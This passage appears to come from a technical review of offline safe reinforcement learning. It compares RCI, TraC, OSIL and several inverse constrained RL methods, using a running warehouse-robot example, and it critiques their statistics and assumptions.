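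The experiments compare RCI with three baselines that use the same policy learner. "Reward-Only" ignores safety, and "Sparse" uses the original cost of 1 at the stop. "Hazard" adds two estimated probabilities at each step: that the step belongs to an unsafe run, and that it is the stopping point. The first probability resembles the classifier in RLSF, which labels every step safe or unsafe according to its run. For an unbraked robot, it would add a cost of about 0.40 at step 1 and 0.475 at each of steps 2 and 3, so the same risk counts several times.

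RCI had fewer violations than Sparse and Hazard on both tasks. Gelo and colleagues describe the reduction as roughly fivefold but don't specify which baseline they mean. They also plotted the critics' cost estimates on a map of the road. The Sparse critic gave high costs only to the unsafe positions, and the Hazard critic only to a small area around them. With RCI, the cost rose gradually as the car approached other traffic. This is good evidence that redistribution gets information about the stop to earlier states.

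The policies also responded to the budget. Under the strictest budget, the car kept a large distance from other vehicles and left the highway, which did not count as a violation because the evaluator checked only the distance to other vehicles. The arm, given a strict budget, avoided the hazard so strongly that it often failed at its task.

These tasks are a poor test of long delays. The gripper moves in small increments, so it can still avoid the hazard until shortly before entering it. On the highway, the distances and speeds that lead to a violation are visible in the state. Neither task has an early mistake that stays hidden for hundreds of steps.

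Deleting the part of a run after a stop also changes the total reward. If the learner treats a stop as the end of the run, reward alone discourages violations in the driving task, because the car loses the reward it would have earned by driving on. In the arm task, reward alone can encourage violations, because the reward at every step is minus the arm's distance to the target and a shorter run accumulates a smaller penalty.

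Liu and colleagues tested BCQ-Lagrangian on a selection of tasks from the DSRL benchmark, giving it the true cost of every step. Its average cost was still 2.88 times the limit in Safety Gymnasium and 3.7 times the limit in Bullet. RCI's results are therefore better evidence that redistribution helps BCQ-Lagrangian than that the resulting policies are safe enough to use.

### How the policies were selected

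For each method, Gelo and colleagues tried five budgets and trained three policies per budget. They then evaluated the policy with the fewest violations over 1,000 new runs. As with QPT, this selection requires a simulator and favours policies that tested well by luck.

If the results of 15 policies differed only by chance and were normally distributed, the best would on average be about 1.7 standard deviations better than the mean, compared with about 0.8 for the best of three. Reward-Only has no budget to vary, so it had fewer chances to produce a good result by luck. Sparse and Hazard had as many chances as RCI, so comparing RCI with them is fairer.

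Gelo and colleagues set the budgets at the 10th to 50th percentiles of the total costs in the log. Every total is either 0 or 1, so a budget can only be 0, which allows no violations, or 1, which allows a violation in every run. Yet the arm behaves differently under three budgets. The experiments must therefore have used some other measure of total cost, which the paper does not explain.

### Does safety cost any reward?

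Gelo and colleagues ran a t-test to check whether RCI earned less reward than the unconstrained policy in the driving task. The p-value was 0.35, and they conclude that there was no statistically significant loss. However, the test used five training runs per method, each with a different random seed, which is too few to show that the reward was unaffected.

A p-value of 0.35 means that if the methods were equally good, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 35% of the time. It is not evidence that they are equally good. With a t-value of 0.9962 and five seeds each, the 95% interval for the true difference extends to about 3.3 times the observed difference in the same direction and 1.3 times in the opposite direction. The test therefore cannot rule out a loss of that size, and whether such a loss would matter depends on how large the observed difference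 is.

A small test can easily miss a real effect. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two versions of a learning algorithm on a simulated running robot. With five seeds each, the p-value was 0.1, and they calculated a 51% chance of missing a difference as large as the one they observed. With ten seeds each, the p-value fell to 0.0037.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, gives a formula for the number of seeds. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$, each method needs about

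$$n\approx\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. If $\sigma$ is 0.05, a difference of 0.05 requires 16 seeds per method and a difference of 0.02 requires 99. Five seeds would be enough only for differences of about 0.09 or more. The variation in the driving task may be larger or smaller than this. A better test would set the largest acceptable loss of reward in advance and check whether the interval excludes it.

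### Faulty labels and other logs

Gelo and colleagues also tested RCI on driving logs with faulty labels. In one test, they moved each stop by up to 15 steps in either direction. In another, they reversed the labels of 20% of the runs and put the false stops at random steps. Violations increased less with RCI than with Sparse or Hazard, and rewards stayed stable. RCI also had fewer violations than the baselines when the log contained only runs from the reward-seeking policies or only random actions. Each of these comparisons used three seeds.

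The predicted costs should be somewhat robust to wrong labels because they average over many labels. Reversing 20% of the labels turns a true risk $p$ into an apparent risk of $0.2+0.6p$. The predicted cost becomes 0.44 for the shortcut and 0.224 for the long way, so the difference shrinks from 0.36 to 0.216, but the shortcut still has the higher cost. Sparse does no such averaging before the critic, which has to learn directly from costs at the wrong steps.

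Faulty labels distort the totals more, since even a policy that never caused a violation would have an apparent cost of 0.2. With a budget below 0.2, the multiplier would keep rising, as with TraCeS, and make the policy more cautious. Some of the resistance to faulty labels may therefore come from extra caution, although the stable rewards suggest that the effect was small in these tests.

Gelo and colleagues say that the driving critic's map confirms that RCI recovers "meaningful temporal causality", but in their list of limitations they more carefully describe the associations that RCI learns as "statistical, not causal". The map supports only the weaker statement, because any model that had learned to predict when a car would get too close would also show the cost rising near other vehicles. Likewise, the refund for braking in the warehouse log would be just as large if dry floors, rather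 than braking, had prevented the crashes.

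## Learning from good and bad runs without recorded costs or step labels

RCI needs someone to find the first unsafe step in every bad run. Two other offline methods start from whole runs sorted into groups. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) introduced TraC, which divides a log into runs to copy and runs to avoid. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) starts from a small set of bad runs and a large mixed set, neither of which includes rewards or costs.

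### How TraC sorts the runs

TraC labels every run whose total cost exceeds the budget as undesirable. It ranks the other runs by total reward, labels the top $x$% as desirable, and can also label the bottom $y$% as undesirable. Gong and colleagues set $x$ and $y$ to 50 and 0 for the Bullet tasks, 50 and 50 for Safety Gymnasium, and 25 and 0 for MetaDrive.

The sorting therefore needs only each run's total reward and a yes-or-no label for whether its total cost was within the budget. The experiments calculated total costs from the costs that DSRL records at every step. Changing the budget requires sorting the runs and training the policy again.

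With the Bullet settings, the warehouse log gives these piles. The other 39 safe runs, all by the long way, go in neither.

| Run | Desirable | Undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, braking | 9 | 1 |
| Shortcut, no braking | 21 | 19 |
| Long way | 9 | 2 |

TraC applies the budget to each recorded run separately, so it doesn't directly control how often the new policy produces a bad run. For example, budgets of 0.05 and 0.9 produce the same groups of good and bad runs, because each run has a cost of either 0 or 1.

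### The policy as its own classifier

TraC first trains a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to imitate the whole log. It then trains a copy, $\pi$, using the score

$$\psi(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t\,\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\tau$ is a run and $\alpha$ sets the scale. The score is positive if the new policy is more likely than the reference to take the run's actions, apart from the effect of discounting. A sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability that the run is desirable. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(\psi)$ for desirable runs and $-\log(1-\sigma(\psi))$ for undesirable ones, with weights that depend on the pile and the run's reward. There is no separate classifier, since the only way to classify a run correctly is to make its actions more or less likely.

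The score comes from reward maximisation with a penalty for deviating from the reference policy. For the best policy under that penalty, $\alpha\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals the action's advantage, so the score adds up how good the run's actions were. TraC chooses a policy whose implied advantages separate good runs from bad ones, without estimating those advantages from rewards or costs.

The undesirable pile helps the warehouse robot learn to brake. A policy that imitated only the desirable pile would, like CDT, brake on just 30% of its shortcut trips. But 19 of the 22 undesirable runs took the shortcut without braking, and TraC learns to avoid such runs. With the Bullet settings and no discounting, the policy that minimises TraC's loss takes the braked shortcut about 99% of the time. TraC learns this without estimating any risk, but the policy collides in about 10% of runs, twice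 the budget of 0.05.

TraC does not identify which step was at fault. It pushes every action in a run in the same direction, and only the discount changes the size of the push. In Safety Gymnasium, it trains on segments that cover three-quarters of a run, with a discount factor of 0.99 counted from the start of the segment, so the 500th action has less than 1% of the weight of the first. This favours early decisions, whereas discounting in a cost critic makes distant harm count for less. In MetaDrive, TraC does not discount, but each segment covers only a quarter of a run and takes the label of the whole run, even if the violation happened outside the segment.

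TraC is simpler to train because it doesn't try to identify which steps made a run unsafe. It needs no cost critic, chain of backups or Lagrange multiplier. But it produces only a policy, with no cost function to inspect or reuse, whereas the cost function RLSF learns could be used to train a different robot.

### Results for TraC

Gong and colleagues tested TraC on all 38 DSRL tasks, which average about 2,000 logged runs each. Their baselines included imitation, CPQ, CDT and Lagrangian methods. *DexDICE* later reported new results for TraC on its modified version of the benchmark. The table gives average reward and cost, and the cost limit is 1.

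| Method and test | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet | MetaDrive | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraC, original test | 0.40 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 34 of 38 |
| Imitation of safe runs, original test | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 31 of 38 |
| TraC, retest with true rewards and costs | 0.38 / 0.75 | 0.62 / 0.52 | 0.34 / 0.04 | 30 of 38 |
| TraC, retest with guessed labels | 0.19 / 0.86 | 0.35 / 0.53 | 0.23 / 0.04 | 29 of 38 |

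In the original test, TraC exceeded the limit on CarCircle1, CarCircle2, SwimmerVelocity and HalfCheetahVelocity. It outperformed imitation of safe runs mainly by earning more reward, especially in MetaDrive. The retest supports the claim that TraC is usually safe, but TraC's MetaDrive policies were much more cautious in the retest than in the original test.

For the last row, *DexDICE* replaced the recorded rewards and costs with estimates from two classifiers. One was trained on ten high-reward runs and the other on ten safe runs, with each set compared against the whole log. TraC stayed within the limit on almost as many tasks as it did with the recorded values, so it can tolerate poor cost information, but its reward in Safety Gymnasium halved.

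Much of TraC's success depends on its first stage, imitation. Without it, the average reward on the Bullet tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and the average cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. Replacing the reference policy in the score with a uniform one raised the average cost to 0.99, but all of the increase came from AntCircle, where the cost rose from 0.98 to 4.73.

Gong and colleagues also compared training on both desirable and undesirable runs with training on each kind alone in three tasks, and using both worked best. Training on only the desirable runs gave high rewards and fairly low costs. Training on only the undesirable runs usually gave very low rewards and sometimes very high costs, because those runs show the policy what to avoid but not what to do.

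The experiments don't isolate the effect of having more unsafe runs in the log. The closest test varied the ratio of the total weight on desirable runs to that on undesirable runs from 1:4 to 2:1. Across three tasks and four settings, the cost exceeded the limit only once, at 1.18 on AntCircle. Rewards fell somewhat as the weight on desirable runs increased, for example from 0.21 to 0.14 on CarPush1. The paper attributes this drop to a higher setting reducing the weight on desirable runs, which contradicts its own formula.

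The effect of changing $x$ and $y$ depended on the task. On AntCircle, the cost fell as the desirable pile grew, and was lowest when the undesirable pile contained no low-reward safe runs. On a MetaDrive task, increasing either percentage lowered both reward and cost.

### How OSIL infers a cost

OSIL's bad runs, called "non-preferred", must have both high reward and high cost. Its mixed set, called the union set, contains high-reward runs with any level of cost, including the bad runs. Someone still has to recognise the bad runs, but doesn't have to measure their cost or find the unsafe steps.

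A neural network gives every state and action a cost $\tilde c$ between 0 and 1. If $C(\tau)$ is the discounted sum of these costs, the model's probability that a bad run $\tau_N$ costs more than a union run $\tau_U$ is

$$P(\tau_N\succ\tau_U)=\frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)}+e^{C(\tau_U)}}.$$

Training maximizes this probability, although some union runs are just as unsafe. In practice, OSIL compares segments of five steps. A second loss term gives steps in the same segment similar internal representations, which encourages the network to give them similar costs.

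For the warehouse robot, suppose the bad set contains the 22 runs with a collision and the union set contains the full log. The robot failed to brake in 86% of the bad runs but only 40% of the union runs, so giving a cost to not braking helps to separate the two sets. If costs depend only on the route, the braking choice and the outcome, the best-fitting costs without discounting or the second loss term are roughly 0.7 for taking the shortcut, 1 for not braking and 1 for colliding. The other steps cost 0.

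Unlike the classifier in RLSF, this model assigns cost to the early choices without a critic. But the cost measures how typical a step is of bad runs, not whether the step caused the bad outcome. A run that arrives safely without braking has a total cost of 1.7, while a run that ends in a collision on the long way has a total cost of only 1.

### How OSIL stays close to the data

OSIL also has to manage without rewards. Its substitute is a lower bound on the new policy's reward, in terms of the policy $\pi_U$ that produced the union runs. The derivation starts from a known identity: the reward difference between two policies equals the discounted sum of one policy's advantages along the other's runs. Let $\epsilon$ be the size of the largest advantage. In any state, the expected advantage is at most $2\epsilon$ times the probability that the two policies choose different actions, if their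 choices are matched as closely as possible. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, limits that probability. Adding up the steps limits how much reward the new policy can lose:

$$R_U-R_{\text{new}}\;\le\;\frac{2\epsilon\,\sqrt{D}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $R_U$ and $R_{\text{new}}$ are the expected rewards of $\pi_U$ and the new policy $\pi$, and $D$ is the largest KL divergence between them in any state.

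Bringing $\pi$ closer to $\pi_U$ tightens the bound, so Burnwal and colleagues train the policy to imitate the union runs instead of maximising reward. The guarantee is weak, because with $\gamma=0.99$ and a maximum divergence of 0.01, the policy could still lose 20 times $\epsilon$. OSIL also minimises only the average divergence over the recorded states, so large differences can remain in rare ones.

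A cost critic $Q_c$ learns from the inferred costs, and the policy minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{union}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big].$$

The first term imitates all union runs, both safe and unsafe. The second pulls the policy towards actions with a lower predicted cost. OSIL therefore relies on imitation to stay near recorded behaviour and on the critic to favour safer actions there, without filtering for the safe part of the data.

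As printed, the penalty applies to the state $s_0$ at the start of a run. This would discourage the robot from taking the shortcut but never teach it to brake. Since training uses short segments, the code may treat the first state of each segment as $s_0$, which would solve the problem.

The weight $\lambda$ rises when the policy's actions look costlier than the recorded ones and falls when they look safer. If every chosen action looks costlier by 1, the weight is about 2.7 times its base value. The formula omits the original problem's cost budget, so a user can make the policy more cautious by raising the base value but can't set a specific limit, such as a collision rate below 5%.

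### Results for OSIL

Burnwal and colleagues used six DSRL tasks, three with speed limits and three in which a robot must navigate around hazards. They used each run's total reward and cost to build the piles, then deleted the rewards and costs from the training data. The union set contained all runs above 50% of the reward range, and the bad pile contained 50 of these from the top 30% by cost. On PointCircle2, the 673 union runs had an average cost of 130, while the bad runs averaged 248.

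The baselines were plain imitation of the union set, two methods that weight the imitated steps, and SafeDICE, which estimates how often a safe policy would visit each state and action. OSIL was safer overall and kept its reward high. Its cost was comparable to CDT's, which had access to the true rewards and costs. CDT is a modest standard, because it exceeded the cost limit on all three navigation tasks in the benchmark results that Gong and colleagues report, with costs of 1.05, 1.12 and 1.68.

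Replacing the learned cost with the true one made almost no difference on the speed-limit tasks and improved the results on PointCircle2. On PointGoal1 and PointButton1, the learned cost led to safe policies that earned less reward. Burnwal and colleagues also compared the total learned and true costs of each run and found a good match on three tasks and a partial match on the others. Comparing only totals would not reveal costs assigned to the wrong steps.

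On PointCircle2, OSIL's performance declined gradually as the number of bad runs fell from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, and as the union set shrank from 673 runs to 100. It still did better than the baselines at every size. It also beat them when 20% of the runs labeled bad were drawn at random from the union set, though its performance fell as that share rose to 50%.

A more serious problem was that none of the methods learned a safe policy on either task tested when the bad runs had low rewards and the union set also included low-reward runs. A run can earn little reward in many ways, and a small set of bad runs can't show which of them are dangerous. This matters for accident records because a crash that stops a run often lowers its reward too.

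### The case for judging whole runs

Gong and colleagues argue that limits on individual steps can be too strict or too loose when the requirement applies to the whole run. Suppose the total cost of a 1,000-step run must not exceed 20. A limit of 0.02 per step keeps the total within 20, but it forbids any step with a cost of 1, even though the run could include up to 20 such steps. Raising the limit to 1 per step allows those steps, but it also allows a total cost of 1,000.

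CPQ's limit has a related fault. It compares the predicted future cost of each action with the full budget, regardless of how much cost the run has already accumulated. Without discounting, an agent that has accumulated a cost of 19 in a run could still take an action expected to lead to another 15.

This is a good argument against fixed limits, but not against per-step costs. A Lagrangian method limits the expected total cost, and QPT compares each action with the remaining budget. TraC's policy takes only the current state as input, so it can't choose safer actions as the budget runs out unless the state records past violations.

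*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) provides stronger support by comparing selecting whole runs with giving individual steps more or less weight. Even with exact values, reweighting steps did not produce safe runs. The paper's explanation is that avoiding a hazard can take several coordinated actions, and reweighting breaks them up. Imitating only the truly safe runs met the budget on eight of nine tasks, including PointGoal1, where none of the step-based methods helped.

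### Good actions in bad runs

The main objection is that a bad run may consist mostly of good actions. With a budget of 20, a 1,000-step run with 21 violations of cost 1 goes in TraC's undesirable pile, and TraC discourages its 979 harmless actions along with the violations. A run with 19 violations can go in the desirable pile, where TraC encourages all 19. Many of these errors cancel out in a large log, because TraC encourages and discourages an action about equally if it is equally common in both piles. The errors don't cancel for an emergency manoeuvre that robots use mainly when a collision is already likely, because it appears more often in the undesirable pile.

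Whole-run learning also makes it harder to combine the good parts of different runs, a process called stitching. If one run handles the first half of a route well and another handles the second half well, a critic can connect the two halves at a state the runs share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that value-based methods can do this even when no recorded run was good throughout, while models that imitate recorded sequences may fail. *GAS* (2026) makes the same criticism of CDT. If every run in the log exceeds the budget, TraC has no desirable runs.

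*CORMA* (2026) describes a direct test of stitching that removes every run meeting the required combination of safety budgets. Its sequence model still showed some ability to combine safe behaviour from the remaining runs. Gong and colleagues did not test TraC this way. The objection applies less to OSIL because it also imitates actions from bad runs and uses a critic to judge them, but its inferred cost can still penalise harmless steps that are common in bad runs.

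*SafeMIL*, an earlier method from the same team (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025), addresses this mislabelling. A segment of a bad run can show good behaviour, so the method compares the average costs of two groups of segments, one from bad runs and one from a mixed log. Averaging makes a few harmless segments matter less. In tests on SwimmerVelocity with groups of 1 to 128 segments, larger groups gave safer policies until the results levelled off.

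SafeMIL normally weights each run by its total learned cost. Burnwal and colleagues also tried weighting each step separately and found similar reward and safety on SwimmerVelocity and PointGoal1. Step-based methods failed on PointGoal1 in *Certified Safety Curation*, but they used different weights and training data, so the two results may not conflict. Two tasks are too few to show that the choice between weighting runs and weighting steps rarely matters.

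*Certified Safety Curation* gives another reason to be careful with step costs learned from comparisons of runs, as in OSIL. Its learned values ranked whole runs reliably, but agreement about which steps belonged in the top 1% ranged from 39% to 92% across tasks and random seeds. The comparisons constrain only each run's total, so two models can identify the same runs as bad but assign high costs to different steps.

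## Inferring a constraint from what safe experts avoid

TraC and OSIL need runs that somebody has recognised as bad. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) instead takes safe demonstrations and a known reward, and searches for the constraint that best explains why the experts didn't earn more. For example, if a driver who is paid by the trip always takes the longer road, there is probably something wrong with the shorter one.

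Inferring a constraint from what experts avoid removes much of the difficulty of delay. Experts who stay off the warehouse shortcut have already traced the collision at step 4 back to the choice at step 1, so the learner can copy their conclusion, though it also copies their mistakes.

### The likelihood of a detour

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a statistical method. They assume that experts prefer rewarding runs but don't always choose the best one. If $C$ is the set of forbidden states and actions, a run $\tau$ that obeys $C$ has probability

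$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z(C)},$$

and any other run has probability 0. $R(\tau)$ is the run's total reward, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all runs that obey $C$, which makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta=0$ the expert acts at random, and with a large $\beta$ it almost always picks the best run. Of all distributions with the same average reward, this one is the most spread out, hence the name "maximum entropy".

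The warehouse robot's shortcut has a reward of 1 and the long way has a reward of 0. If each route counts as a single run and $\beta=1$, an unconstrained expert takes the shortcut with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. The likelihood of 50 demonstrations all going the long way is $0.269^{50}$ without a constraint, about 3 in $10^{29}$, and 1 if the shortcut is off limits.

The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so a constraint can raise the likelihood only by shrinking $Z(C)$. The best constraint removes as much probability as possible without ruling out any demonstration, which, taken literally, means forbidding everything the experts didn't do.

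Scobee and Sastry avoid that result by building the constraint from small pieces, each forbidding one state, action or feature, such as a type of floor. Each round, their algorithm adds the piece that removes the most remaining probability. It stops when another piece would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated runs, measured by KL divergence. They prove that the pieces chosen so far always remove at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size. This guarantees a reasonably good search, but doesn't show that the chosen pieces are real constraints.

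The algorithm also works backward from states with no permitted actions left. It forbids any action that is certain to lead to one, and repeats this until there are no new actions to forbid. MoViL shrinks its safe sets in much the same way.

In a test with 100 simulated demonstrations on a 9-by-9 grid, the algorithm found constraints that had affected the experts' routes. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because that move led away from the goal and the experts had no reason to make it. In another test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also marked three squares outside it as forbidden.

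### A neural network in place of a list

Adding constraints one at a time is impractical when states and actions are continuous. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural classifier $\zeta(s,a)$, which is near 1 for permitted steps and near 0 for forbidden ones. A run's score $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product over its steps. The likelihood then has the gradient

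$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{experts}}\big[\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the best policy under the current constraint, with some randomness as in the formula above. The first term raises the score of whatever the experts do, and the second lowers the score of whatever the policy does. Training alternates between updating the classifier and retraining the policy. The robot's first policy takes the shortcut 73% of the time, so the classifier marks the shortcut down and the next policy takes it less often. A penalty on low scores discourages the classifier from forbidding more than it needs to.

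Retraining the policy is slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse its runs for several classifier updates. They weight each step by the ratio of its new score to its old one, and collect new runs once the old and new policies would differ too much.

The researchers tested ICRL on two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, whose experts never went beyond a certain line. Both ICRL and a variant of a standard imitation method matched the experts' performance. The researchers then used the constraints learned from Ant to train a simple Point robot with a different reward and an Ant with two disabled legs. Only the ICRL constraint led to expert-level performance. The baselines' constraints also prevented violations, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint. This is good evidence that constraints that forbid less transfer better. It is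 little evidence about delayed outcomes, because crossing the line is itself the violation.

Computing the gradient's second term requires a simulator in which the policy can run and break rules it hasn't yet learned. Anwar and colleagues left the problem of learning from logs alone to future work.

### Reweighting a log instead of running a policy

*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduced an offline method called ICSDICE. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) calls it the primary earlier offline method and uses it as the main baseline. ICSDICE learns from a fixed log of expert runs and runs from other policies that may have broken the constraint. The log records the reward at every step but no costs.

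ICSDICE uses visit frequencies instead of new runs. Let $d(s,a)$ be how often a policy would visit state $s$ and take action $a$, and let $d_O(s,a)$ be how often the log contains that step. Weighting each recorded step by $d/d_O$ makes the log resemble runs of that policy, even if nobody has tried it.

The weights must describe a possible policy, so visits leaving each state have to match visits entering it:

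$$\sum_a d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\rho_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a').$$

Here $\rho_0(s)$ is the probability that a run starts in $s$, and $P$ gives the probability of moving to $s$ given the previous state and action.

In the original log of 100 runs, the robot took the shortcut in 50 and braked in 10 of those. To match a robot that always takes the shortcut and brakes, without discounting, the shortcut choice gets a weight of 2, braking gets 10, and not braking and taking the long way each get 0. The flow into the braking decision is $0.5\times2=1$ and the flow out is $0.1\times10=1$, so the weights are consistent. Reweighting cannot recreate an action that is missing from the log.

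Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe how ICSDICE gets from these frequencies to a constraint. It looks for "superior" distributions, which earn more reward than the experts. If the experts did as well as the constraint allowed, every superior distribution must break it somewhere. ICSDICE therefore gives a positive cost to at least one step in each, choosing steps that the experts never took. To find the best policy under the current costs, it maximises

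$$\mathbb{E}_{d}[r]-\beta_r D_f(d\,\|\,d_O)$$

over distributions that satisfy the flow equation and avoid every step with a cost. $D_f$ measures the distance from the log, and $\beta_r$ sets how much that distance counts. The method also favours sparse costs, so that few steps are forbidden.

Suppose the robot's log also includes 50 expert runs by the long way. Any policy that sometimes takes the shortcut earns more reward than the experts, and every such policy chooses the shortcut at step 1. Forbidding that choice is enough to explain why the experts forgo the extra reward. Forbidding both braking and not braking at step 2 would also explain it, but would require two costs. A learner that prefers sparse costs can therefore assign the cost to the early decision, even if the log contains no collisions.

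Quan and colleagues report that ICSDICE recovered constraints more accurately than the baselines and worked on high-dimensional tasks. But the log must include the higher-reward behaviour that the experts avoid. If nobody had taken the shortcut, no reweighting of the log would yield more reward than the experts received, and ICSDICE would have no basis for forbidding it.

### Learning from the experts' steps alone

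Zhang and colleagues object that the extra runs in ICSDICE's log may be dangerous to collect. Their method, CF-KKT, uses only safe demonstrations. It relies on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which any optimal solution to a well-behaved constrained problem satisfies. Suppose a robot gets more reward the faster it drives, yet its expert always drives at exactly 2 metres per second. A constraint must be keeping the expert from exceeding that speed.

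CF-KKT first trains a model of how actions change the state, using the expert data. It then trains a neural constraint $\hat c(s,a)$, which is positive for forbidden steps. The loss for each expert step grows if

- a small change would raise the reward and the constraint doesn't account for the expert's restraint;
- $\hat c$ is positive, although the expert took the step;
- the constraint has a price at a step where it isn't active.

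Another term keeps $\hat c$ close to zero on expert steps. This term could make the constraint too strict if the experts stay well away from danger.

The method also uses the model to alter the demonstrations slightly so that they earn more reward. It treats these simulated runs as examples of what the constraint forbids, so nobody has to carry them out. Zhang and colleagues report that CF-KKT recovered constraints better than existing offline methods and produced safer policies, using less data.

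Because the changes are small, CF-KKT is best suited to limits that experts reach, such as a maximum speed. It is less suited to the shortcut example, because no small change turns the long way into the shortcut, and a model trained only on the long way can't predict what would happen on the shortcut.

Delay is another difficulty. For a whole run, the exact conditions include a value $\nu_{t-1}$ for a small change in the state at step $t$. In one dimension,

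$$\nu_{t-1}=\frac{\partial r}{\partial s_t}+\nu_t\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t}-\lambda_t\frac{\partial c}{\partial s_t},$$

where $f$ predicts the next state and $\lambda_t$ is the price of the constraint at step $t$. Like the Bellman equation, this carries a late constraint back to earlier steps, so it can explain why an expert slows down well before a bend. To train on single steps in random order, Zhang and colleagues replace these linked values with separate bounded ones. The loss no longer ties neighbouring steps together, and may therefore blame an early slowdown on a speed limit at that point. If the form of the constraint is known, such as a circle of unknown size and position, they keep the conditions for the whole run and solve for the unknown numbers.

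### Imitation without a cost function

*DexDICE* describes a method that skips the cost function altogether. It uses one set of safe demonstrations that may be slow, another of fast demonstrations that may be unsafe, and a larger unlabelled log. With $d_S$ and $d_P$ as the visit frequencies of the safe and fast experts, it solves

$$\min_d D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(s,a)=0\text{ wherever }d_S(s,a)=0 .$$

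The policy should imitate the fast experts as closely as possible while doing only things that the safe experts have done. Suppose the safe experts took the long way 45 times and the shortcut with braking five times, while the fast experts took the shortcut 40 times without braking and ten times with braking. Only the shortcut with braking appears in both sets, so the ideal policy takes it every time. A policy that imitated the safe experts would take it only 10% of the time.

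This is the "forbid everything unseen" rule that Scobee and Sastry avoided. It is less harmful here because a separate set of experts supplies the incentive to work quickly. The paper proves that the ideal policy has a high probability of never visiting an unsafe region, but this guarantee holds only if every step in the safe set is actually safe. If the braked shortcut has a 10% collision rate, there is a 59% chance that five runs will include no collision. The method also requires a workable policy within the overlap, and there would be none if the safe experts always went the long way and the fast ones always took the shortcut.

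### Different constraints, same behaviour

Liu and colleagues call ICRL ill-posed in their survey because many constraints can explain the same demonstrations. In the warehouse, one constraint could forbid choosing the shortcut at step 1, and another could forbid a stretch of floor that every shortcut run crosses at step 3. Both give the 50 demonstrations a likelihood of 1. More data of the same kind would not show which is right, just as it would not resolve the ambiguity between cost and budget that Low and colleagues found. The difference would matter for a robot that starts halfway along the shortcut.

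An algorithm can choose among possible constraints by preferring the smallest, but the real constraint may be larger. The survey also describes a 2024 method that aims to infer a constraint at least as strict as the true one, at a confidence level the user sets. The user can tell from the result whether to collect more demonstrations. The method doesn't identify the true constraint, but being too cautious is usually more acceptable than being too permissive.

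Liu and Zhu (2022) consider a narrower problem, in which the reward and the cost are both weighted sums of known features and experts maximise reward minus cost, with some randomness. For any given reward, finding the weights of the cost is then a strictly convex problem, so it has at most one solution. At that solution, the learned policy produces each feature as often as the experts do.

Let the robot's only feature be "took the shortcut", with a cost of $\omega$. If experts take it 10% of the time and $\beta=1$, then

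$$\frac{e^{1-\omega}}{e^{1-\omega}+1}=0.1,\quad\text{so}\quad\omega\approx3.2 .$$

If the experts never take the shortcut, no finite cost fits. If the shortcut always passes a loading bay, adding "passed the loading bay" as a feature means the two costs can't be uniquely determined, because only their sum affects behaviour. Even a unique answer can be wrong, since the real danger may depend on something that isn't on the list of features.

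### Reasons other than danger

Experts may avoid an action just because it is slow. Suppose 50 experts all take the shortcut and brake, and that braking does not reduce their reward. With $\beta=1$, the model assigns a probability of 42% to braked shortcuts, 42% to unbraked ones and 16% to long-way runs. The greedy algorithm first forbids not braking, which is correct and raises the probability of each demonstration to 73%. Forbidding the long way would then raise it to 100% and reduce the KL divergence by 0.31. This reduction is well above the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used, so the algorithm also forbids the long way, even though it is the safest route in the building.

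With $\beta=3$, the model already predicts that experts will avoid the slow route, so the same ban improves the match by only 0.05 and the algorithm stops before adding it. Underestimating how strongly experts care about reward can therefore turn an ordinary preference into a prohibition. Overestimating it makes a harmless detour look like evidence of danger.

Demonstrations of several tasks can help. If experts on another task take the long way, a constraint that covers both tasks cannot forbid it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) looks for one constraint that explains experts with different rewards. The survey describes a more cautious method that accepts a policy only if its average features are a mixture of those of the demonstrated policies. If the cost is a weighted sum of those features and every demonstrated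 policy is within budget, every accepted policy is too. The experts don't have to be optimal, but the method also rejects safe policies that fall outside these mixtures.

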